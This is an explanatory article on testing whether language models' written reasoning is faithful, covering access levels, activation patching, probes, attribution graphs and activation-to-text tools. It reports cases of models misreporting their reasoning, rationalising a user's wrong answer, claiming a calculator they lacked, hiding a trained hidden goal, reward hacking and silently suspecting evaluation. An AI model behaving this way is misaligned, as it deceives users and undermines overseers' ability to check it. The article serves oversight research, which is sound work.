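# White-Box and Logit-Only Tests of Faithfulness in Language Models: What Access Each Needs and What Each Can Show

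## Faithful explanations and levels of access to a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers questions, and most current models can also write reasons for their answers, either as working before the answer or as an explanation afterwards when a user asks for one. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what actually produced the answer. The reasons models write usually read well, but that does not make them faithful. Faithfulness matters in practice because people read a model's reasoning to check the model.

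Researchers test faithfulness in two broad ways. Some examine the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer, and sometimes change them. Others edit the text the model sees and measure how the answer, or the model's confidence in it, changes. Anyone with a chat window can edit a prompt, but changing internal numbers requires a copy of the model or the owner's help.

Faithfulness tests are needed because a model can explain its answer with a method it did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers instead found two parallel paths inside the model, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which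 combined to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add without such help. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tools.

### From question to answer

Before a model processes a question, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split numbers, so suppose for simplicity that 36, 59 and 95 are each one token.

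The model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are fixed in training and stay the same for every question. It uses the weights and the question to compute activations, layer by layer, with a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Changing 59 to 58 in the question changes the activations but not the weights. The two paths that Anthropic traced are patterns in the activations. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the score for 95, would change in response to a tiny change in an activation, a weight or the numbers that represent the token 59. Computing a gradient requires using calculus to work backwards through the network from that output.

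After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and so log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a model assigns logits of 12 to the correct token, 95, 9 to 85 and 8 to 94. The probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the log-probabilities are about −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07. The logit margin, which is the correct token's logit minus that of the strongest wrong token, is 12 − 9 = 3. The log-probabilities of these two tokens also differ by 3, because computing log-probabilities subtracts the same quantity from every logit. Anyone who can see both log-probabilities can therefore calculate the margin without seeing the logits. They can't recover the logits' absolute level, because adding 100 to all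 three logits would leave every probability unchanged.

The model then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This loop allows a chain of thought to influence the answer. If the model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9", it then computes 95 from text that includes those tokens, although they may not affect the result. The explanation about carrying that Anthropic collected came after the answer, so it could not have influenced that answer.

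### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should separate two qualities they often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst combination of the two qualities. This hardly matters in a low-stakes sum, but Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to picture a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation of it.

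People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already need to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. A key of correct answers does not help either, because wrong answers also need explaining and a key brings in human ideas of how the model should have reasoned. Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because plausible highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misdescribe the model.

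They found that existing tests relied on a few unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The addition example casts doubt on this assumption. A program that carries the 1 and a model that combines a rough estimate of the total with its last digit both return 95, and they might agree on every other two-digit sum as well. Comparing their answers to other questions can distinguish them only if they disagree on at least one.

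Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so a critic can always find an input where the two diverge. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular neighbourhood of inputs.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

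Some later definitions are causal. The philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a written reasoning step faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output.

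Researchers can test a causal claim by intervening, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what else changes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a pattern for Texas was active as the model produced the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the Texas pattern had played no part in producing the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

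A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different, and an intervention is a way to find out. With a language model, one can run the same text again with a single change, provided that the runs are otherwise repeatable. Li and colleagues checked this and found that two runs without any intervention gave identical texts in every case. When the change is to the prompt or the written reasoning, the test is a behavioural counterfactual. In one of the simplest examples, replacing 59 with 58 changes the output from 95 to 94.

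An explanation can be unfaithful even when it is produced from a model's activations. Šekrst and Geld examine a technique in which one copy of a model turns an activation into an English description and a second copy is trained with it to turn the description back into a closely matching activation. Suppose the description is that the activation fires on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second could then be false with little or no effect on the score, which depends only on how closely the two activations match, not on what the original activation does in the model.

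### Five questions

"Is this explanation faithful?" bundles together several questions with different answers. It helps to give each a name.

1. Input influence: does this part of the input affect the answer? Add "my teacher got 85" to the sum and see whether 95 changes.
2. Disclosure: does the model mention what influenced it? If the answer moves to 85, look for the teacher in the reasoning.
3. Step influence: does this written step affect the answer? Change "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16" and let the model finish.
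4. Route: does the information reach the answer through the written step or around it? The numbers 36 and 59 are still there in the question, and the model may add them directly while the carried 1 sits unused on the page.
5. Mechanism: which internal computation produces the answer? For the sum, Anthropic's reply was a rough-size path and a last-digit path.

Much of the research already divides along these lines. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates studies that plant a hint and check whether the explanation discloses its influence from studies of single steps and the dependencies within a chain. The two kinds of study can give conflicting results for the same model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes the answer, but the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. The hint seems to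 have affected the answer directly, not through the chain of thought. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, the paper requires influence to run P → C → A, with no shortcut from P to A.

Step influence and route are easier to confuse. If the answer stays 95 despite the false "6 + 9 = 16", the model may have ignored the step, or it may have used the step and then corrected the error from the question. If the answer changes to 96, the model evidently can use a number from the written step, but it may not have needed that step in the original run, when the question and the step both pointed to 95.

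Mechanism has had less attention. Most work on chains of thought studies inputs and outputs, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, who instead removed internal concepts shared by a model's reasoning and its direct answer, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Nor does success on an outward question carry over to this one. In a study of hints that appeal to authority, Li and colleagues had a monitor that correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, yet seven separate analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. (A rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor. And the failure to find a compact mechanism does not show that none exists.)

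Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for many different questions, so disagreement between scores is unsurprising. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank, who applied different faithfulness measures to the same data and got conflicting results.

### A ladder of access

What a researcher can ask depends on what the model's owner allows. The table sets out the possibilities roughly from least to most.

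| Access | What the researcher can do | With 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Send a prompt and read the reply | Compare the answers to 36 + 59 and 36 + 58 |
| Visible reasoning | Read the chain of thought | Look for a carried 1 before the 95 |
| Prefill | Write the start of the model's reply or reasoning and let it continue | Open the reasoning with "6 + 9 = 16" |
| Log-probabilities of top tokens | See the likeliest next tokens with their log-probabilities | Read off 95 and 85, but nothing below the cut-off |
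| Scoring of supplied text | Submit any text and get a log-probability for each token in it | Find out how unlikely the answer 17 was |
| Full logits | See the raw score of every token in the vocabulary | Measure the spread of all the scores as well as the lead of 95 |
| Gradients | Compute how fast an output changes with an internal number | See how sensitive the score for 95 is to the token 59 |
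| Reading activations | Record the internal numbers | Find where the last digit, 5, first appears |
| Overwriting activations | Replace internal numbers in mid-computation | Insert the last-digit pattern from 36 + 58 and see whether 95 becomes 94 |
| Holding the weights | Keep, run and alter a copy | Repeat everything above on the same model years later |

The levels are ordered for convenience, and an owner could offer prefill but hide the reasoning, or return gradients but no activations. Access at the same level can also vary in quality. Li and colleagues put a raw reasoning trace on a different tier from a provider's summary of it, because a summary can drop hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Log-probability access varies too. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for finding out what extra training did to a model by comparing its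 next-token scores with the original's, notes that providers cut off their lists at different ranks. With only the top five tokens from each model, the two lists may share few tokens or none. A cutoff can also cause problems when testing a single model. If the edited reasoning pushes 95 out of the top five, the provider no longer returns the log-probability the researcher needs.

Overwriting a model's activations can give evidence about cause that reading them cannot. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code, then trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect from its activations whether the written reasoning contained a given step. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the model's processing of text it had already written.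 The researchers also tested for a causal effect by flattening the activations along the direction that a probe had found. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a modest difference (p = 0.051).

Holding the weights is a separate level of access because a researcher can do nearly everything else without a copy of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Architectural access here means being able to read, differentiate or overwrite the internal computation, no matter whose machine it runs on.

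### Black, grey and white boxes

Most writers group the levels of access under three labels from security and software testing. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse outputs. They define white-box access as access to the full system, including its weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is their term for everything in between, such as access to sampling probabilities.

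Three papers from 2026 divide the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about outside auditors of AI companies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is about investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong.

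| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the raw chain of thought | Log-probabilities, logits, a view of inner activations, further training on custom data | Viewing and changing activations; gradients; full logits; training with a custom objective |
| Brundage and colleagues | Queries and outputs through an external interface | Chain of thought, logits, samples of internal logs | Weights, architecture, training data and all internal components |
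| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Inputs, outputs and observable behaviour | Deployment logs, system prompts, document stores, records of tool use | Weights, training data and the pipeline that produced them |

A raw chain of thought is thus black-box material in one paper and grey-box in another, although both appeared in January 2026 and share two authors. The forensic definition of grey-box covers the model's surroundings but not its internals. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses the term similarly, for an evaluator who knows the client, the users and the industry but works with a closed model. The meaning of white-box also varies. Someone who downloads an open model whose maker kept the training data private has white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, but not as Dehghantanha and Homayoun do, who call the labels a coarse shorthand.

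For tests of faithfulness, the most important distinction is how access to logits and log-probabilities is classified. Charnock and colleagues class both as grey-box, so under their definition a "black-box" method that needs logits is actually grey-box. One reason they give is that log-probabilities can reveal facts about a model's size and architecture. *Diff Mining* also calls its own logit-only technique grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise limits black-box access to outputs alone and lists access to log-probabilities separately.

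Other work uses these terms differently. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) calls its access black-box even though every query returned the model's log-odds, and reserves "white-box" for runs with the weights loaded. This is reasonable for the models it audits, because the log-odds of a yes-or-no predictor are its logit, and such a predictor is built to output a score. A chat model is built to output text, and its owner can choose whether to reveal its scores.

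In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, viewing inner activations also counts as grey-box access, so a method that only reads activations can carry the same label as one that only reads logits. Naming the specific level of access avoids this confusion.

### The claim of Ye and colleagues

The dispute over labels bears on a claim that Ye, Wong and colleagues make in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They measure each reasoning step's causal influence by corrupting the step and recording how far the model's confidence falls. They write that white-box approaches to faithfulness "require architectural access or predefined causal structures", while their own method, which uses behavioural counterfactuals, is "applicable to any model with logit access".

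Architectural access here covers gradients and the reading and overwriting of activations. A predefined causal structure is a diagram of which variables affect which that the researcher fixes before the test, and it is not a level of access. A method might need either one without the other, so the two requirements joined by "or" should be checked separately. "Logit access" is also ambiguous, because the top five log-probabilities and the full list of logits are different levels of access. Ye and colleagues had every logit because they worked with open models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They also had the activations and read them for other measurements in the same paper, so the claim to need only logits applies to their measure of step influence but not to the whole study.

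## Methods that read or change a model's internal activations

Ye and colleagues remark that white-box methods need architectural access. Activation patching, which needs no extra tools, replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run to test whether the answer changes to match the other run's.

### Activation patching

In this example, the clean prompt is 36 + 59 and the corrupted prompt is 36 + 58. Both have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researcher wants to find where the network turns the difference between 59 and 58 into the difference between 95 and 94. In these invented figures, the logit margin for both prompts is the logit of 95 minus the highest logit among all other tokens.

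1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The margin is 3, and the model answers 95.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Now 94 leads, and the margin is −2.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one place, say layer 20 at the last token, overwrite the activations with those saved from the clean run. Let the later layers carry on from the altered numbers.
4. Read the margin at the end. It is 1.5, so the model answers 95 to a prompt that asks for 36 + 58.

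Corrupting the prompt cost 5 points of margin, and the patch won back 3.5 of them:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 70%

A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that restores the whole margin scores 100%. The 70% means that the activations at this place carry enough of the difference between the prompts to restore most of the margin, not that 70% of the computation happens there. Scores from different places need not add up to 100%, since the same information passes through many layers and can score highly at each. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run instead tests whether the model needs the information at that place, and the result can differ if the model has a second path to 95. Neither version can detect anything that depends only on the 36, because it is the same in both runs.

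Someone with only a text interface can't do step 3. Editing a prompt changes the input to the first layer, and the weights determine everything after that, so changing 58 to 59 can alter the activations in every layer at that token and all later ones. The patched run combines one prompt's activations at a single place with the other prompt's activations everywhere else, and in general no text would produce that combination. Log-probabilities are enough to calculate the margin in step 4, but not to save or overwrite activations.

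Patching mainly addresses mechanism, but it can also address route. For example, if the model has written out a carried 1, a researcher can patch the activations at that step and, separately, those at the question, to see which patch changes the answer. A patch chosen to test a causal diagram drawn up in advance is called an interchange intervention.

### Gradients and relevance

Patching one place at a time is slow. A model with 60 layers and a prompt of 500 tokens has 30,000 places to try, each with its own run. Gradients give a rough estimate for all of them from two ordinary runs and one pass backwards through the network. The estimate multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations *a* by the rate at which the margin responds to each:

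estimated change = Σ_i (a_i,clean − a_i,corrupted) × ∂margin/∂a_i

Suppose a place has two activations, which are 0.2 and 1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.9 and 0.5 in the clean one, with gradients of 3 and −1. The estimate is 0.7 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.6, but the actual patch moved the margin by 3.5. The estimate falls short because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and the network does not respond linearly to a large one. Researchers call this shortcut "attribution patching" and can use it to choose a few promising places to patch for real.

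Gradient attribution in its simplest form applies the same idea to the input, scoring how sensitive the logit of 95 is to the token 59. The score measures input influence only locally, so an important token can score near zero if the model is already so certain that small changes make no difference. Someone without internal access can't measure the gradient by editing the prompt, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token.

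Relevance patching uses the same multiplication as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a score from layerwise relevance propagation. This technique distributes the output's score backwards, layer by layer, using rules meant to produce less noisy scores than raw gradients. The rules differ between types of component, so writing them requires knowledge of the architecture.

The Jacobian lens uses gradients averaged over many token positions to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, but some positions contribute very noisy gradients. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each cluster and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. This version, which also uses relevance propagation, revealed the intermediate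 quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens in their tests, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### Probes

A linear probe reads activations and changes nothing. To find out whether a model has the last digit of a sum before it writes the answer, a researcher could collect the activations *a* at one layer for a few thousand sums and label each sum by whether its total ends in 5. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a bias *b* so that this probability comes out high for the right sums:

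p(ends in 5) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

The result works only for that property in that model, and usually only at that layer. It also requires labels. No text interface returns the activations it uses, and output scores can't replace them because they are computed only after the last layer.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. For example, a model might encode the fact that 59 is odd and never use it. Li and colleagues' probes were very accurate, yet the directions they found had only a modest effect on the model's verdicts.

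Correlation can still be enough for a monitor. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. If a probe fires while a model is writing an innocent account of its work, there is reason to suspect that the account fails to disclose cheating. The probe does not establish that the signal caused the cheating.

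### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes find only what a researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. Researchers turned to them because single neurons are hard to interpret, with many firing for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *a* as a combination of a few dictionary entries, called features:

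f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec, minimising ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *f* holds the strength of each feature, and *â* is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error (the first term) plus a penalty (the second) that keeps most features at zero, so a vector of several thousand numbers might be represented by a few dozen active features.

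This training doesn't reward features for being readable. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a person or another model has to name them afterwards, typically by looking at the texts where each one fires most. The usual check measures how well a name predicts where the feature fires in other text, but it can't distinguish what the feature does from something that merely accompanies it.

A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate a layer's multilayer perceptron, the part that processes each token position separately. It learns to predict the perceptron's output from its input. With either tool, a researcher can also turn a feature up or down and let the model continue. This is an intervention, so it can give evidence about mechanism.

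The dictionary has to fit the particular model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee et al. (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained another, with 10 million, for a model that colleagues had given a hidden goal. That model had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers in training, and training had also penalised it for mentioning them. One feature for the biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts that the researchers tried, whatever the topic. One of the biases favoured poems followed by a verse about writing them. Turning down the bias features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to about 12%, which showed an influence that the model had learned not to disclose.

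In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the need for a second network. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata extends the argument to language models but calls it a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum author testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of Goodfire's work on neurons should carry over to other models, but notes that outsiders don't know whether it applies to laboratories' models with non-public architectures. If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip training a dictionary but would still need to read the neurons.

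### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features led from one prompt to one output. To draw one, Lindsey and colleagues build a substitute for the model in which transcoder features replace the neurons. The substitute never matches the original exactly, so for each prompt they add error terms to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, drop the weak links and group related features by hand.

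The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing groups of features in the original model. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their technique holds the activations before a chosen layer at the altered values, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features will agree with the graph. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

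### A calculation that ran backwards

One of the successes concerns a chain of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. A user asked for help with a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine, at least not directly. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and five times that is about 3.8, so the user's answer was wrong, as Anthropic notes in its summary. The model still wrote out working that gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

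The graph showed that the model worked backward from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it, although its written reasoning presents the cosine as a step toward that answer. In the graph, the 4 in the hint and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing by 5. These led to features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" and then to features that promote writing an 8.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. Turning down the "4 / 5 → 0.8" features or the "say 8" features made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Turning down the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8. When they varied the answer in the hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user had suggested.

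Two other prompts provided a comparison. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. It got 8 regardless of the hint, although it did some second-guessing. The other repeated the impossible cosine problem without a suggested answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This is weaker evidence than the case where the model worked backwards from the hint, because the tools could have missed a calculation.

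Changing the hint requires only prompt access, and it is enough to show that the hint influenced the answer. A researcher with the same access could even guess at the backwards division, for instance by suggesting 3 and finding that the model now gave a cosine of 0.6. But the text would not show whether the model had divided or had picked a convenient number in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists prompt edits as the way to detect reasoning that rationalises a bias, but lists only white-box methods for hidden shortcuts, because the written reasoning can be coherent while the model gets its answer partly or wholly by another route. One of its examples is the addition of 36 and 59.

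Lindsey and colleagues note that the cosine case is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result before they looked, which an auditor might not. They also note that the graph does not explain why the model attended to the hint, because the method does not trace what causes attention patterns. This gap made a large difference in another experiment, in which a trick prompt had got the model to begin a dangerous answer. Normally, the model then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. When the researchers switched off features for new sentences, the model mostly refused directly if they held attention fixed, but carried on complying if they let attention respond to the change.

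### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the technique that Šekrst and Geld examine, in which one copy of a model describes an activation and another rebuilds it. The first copy, the "verbalizer", takes the activation vector in place of a word. The "reconstructor" keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. Training rewards the pair for a close match, measured as the fraction of variance explained:

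FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers trained separate pairs for three Claude models, each at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

The score alone does not require readable English. Untrained copies wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the preceding text, and trained both halves on those summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from what it had learned in this initial training.

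In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to compute a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that stored answer instead of using the tool's result. An attribution graph provided a separate check on this hypothesis and supported it. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

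The details in the descriptions are unreliable. Some quotations and names are invented, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme or recurred across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and treat them as hypotheses to confirm by other means.

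Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conceded in May 2026 that nothing in their objective requires the descriptions to be faithful. In October, Šekrst and Geld objected that a close reconstruction does not make a description true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best evidence that the descriptions capture something causal is an experiment in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line in its instructions revealing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then took descriptions of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added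 a random vector instead.

Šekrst and Geld accept the result but draw a weaker conclusion from it. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt that described even numbers as penalised. The state clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. They also note that the evidence came from changing the model and watching its answers, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it means that individual claims in a description become more trustworthy when someone edits them and the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Even then the test isn't foolproof, since changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the same way worked only about half the time.

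The disagreement matters most when there is nothing to check a description against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use their tool to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested without writing this in its output. The descriptions mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers make a scenario more realistic. The tool flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would show the same pattern. They suggest reporting what a description identifies separately from its claims about what the state does, and testing a sample of those claims by intervention.

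### A change of priorities

Anthropic's researchers have moved away from the ambition behind attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One aim is to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, which calls for methods that inspect activations directly, such as activation-to-text tools.

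This is partly because reading a model's chain of thought may be getting less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also increasingly investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, and the answer often depends on what the model was representing when it acted. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar turn at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

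This shifts the focus of faithfulness testing from how a model computes its answer to what it discloses. A monitor that flags a suspicion or motive the model didn't mention can be useful even if it doesn't explain that computation.

### Access without the weights

The methods make different demands on whoever runs the model.

| Method | What it reads | What it overwrites | What someone must train for the model | Questions it addresses |
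|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Activations from one run, output scores from another | Activations at a chosen place | Nothing | Mechanism, route, step influence |
| Gradient attribution, relevance patching | Activations, with gradients or relevance scores | Nothing | Nothing | Input influence, leads on mechanism |
| Linear probes | Activations, usually at one layer | Nothing | A small classifier for each property | Disclosure, leads on mechanism |
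| Sparse autoencoders, transcoders | Activations at one or more layers | Features, if the researcher intervenes | A dictionary, sometimes with millions of features | Mechanism, disclosure |
| Attribution graphs | Features, their links and attention patterns | Features, to check the graph | A transcoder | Mechanism, route |
| Activation-to-text tools | One activation vector at a time | An activation, to test an edited description | Two language models | Disclosure, leads on mechanism |

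These methods all start from internal values that text and log-probabilities don't show, so Ye and colleagues are right that the operations need architectural access. None needs a predefined causal structure. An attribution graph contains a causal diagram, but the researchers derive it from the model's computation on the prompt. They fix the feature labels and groups before testing them, which guards against adjusting the diagram to fit the results.

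Architectural access is possible without holding the weights. For activation patching, an outsider could send the owner two prompts, a layer and a token position, and get back a margin such as 1.5. Much of the technology for this exists. Alongside their paper, Lindsey and colleagues published an interactive viewer that lets anyone follow the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released that model's weights, and the viewer covers only prompts that the company chose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with the website Neuronpedia to let visitors generate descriptions of activations in several open models without running the models themselves.

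Training a tool for a closed model takes more work from the model's owner than running a patch. The owner would have to collect activations from a large amount of text and, for an activation-to-text tool, also train two modified copies of the model. An outsider would then have to trust the owner to run the requested test on the right model and return all the results. How much work and trust this requires depends on what access the owner agrees to give.

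## Tests that need a causal structure fixed in advance

The researcher, not the model's owner, supplies the second requirement in Ye and colleagues' sentence, a predefined causal structure. This structure includes a diagram of which variables affect which and usually a rule for calculating each variable from the ones that affect it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), these rules are equations, and an intervention replaces the equations of the chosen variables with fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. In a structure for 36 + 59, the units digits might determine the answer's last digit and a carry, and the carry and the tens digits might determine the rest of the answer.

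A test can need such a structure, architectural access, both or neither.

| | No hypothesis about the steps in between | Structure fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Change 59 to 58 and compare the answers | Give the model 36 + 59 with reasoning written for 36 + 58, to separate the influence of the question from that of the reasoning |
| Architectural access | Patch activations at one place after another and see which patches change the answer | Patch the activations thought to hold the carry and check for the answer that the structure predicts |

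### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied it to twelve language models. The paper's causal structure has three variables: the question X, the written reasoning R and the answer Y. X can affect Y both through R and directly.

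One of their questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. They had GPT-4 write an altered version, which asks about Neptune instead, and they removed poor alterations by hand. Each question also has its own reasoning. For Vulcan, it concludes that the two gods represent different elements, and for Neptune that they share similar roles. The researchers could then pair either question with either reasoning and collect the answer. In the formulas below, the first subscript stands for the question and the second for the reasoning, with 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version:

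total effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₁]
direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]
indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

Researchers measure the total effect by changing both the question and the reasoning, the direct effect by changing only the question, and the indirect effect by changing only the reasoning. Suppose a researcher does this with many sums like 36 + 59, each altered by 1, and counts how often the model gives the original sum's answer. In these invented figures, it does so 95% of the time with nothing changed, 85% with only the question changed, 25% with only the reasoning changed, and 2% with both changed. The direct effect is 10 points, the indirect effect is 70, and the total effect is 93. The direct and indirect effects add up to 80 points rather than 93 because changing the question lowers the rate by 23 points when the reasoning has also changed, but by only 10 when it hasn't.

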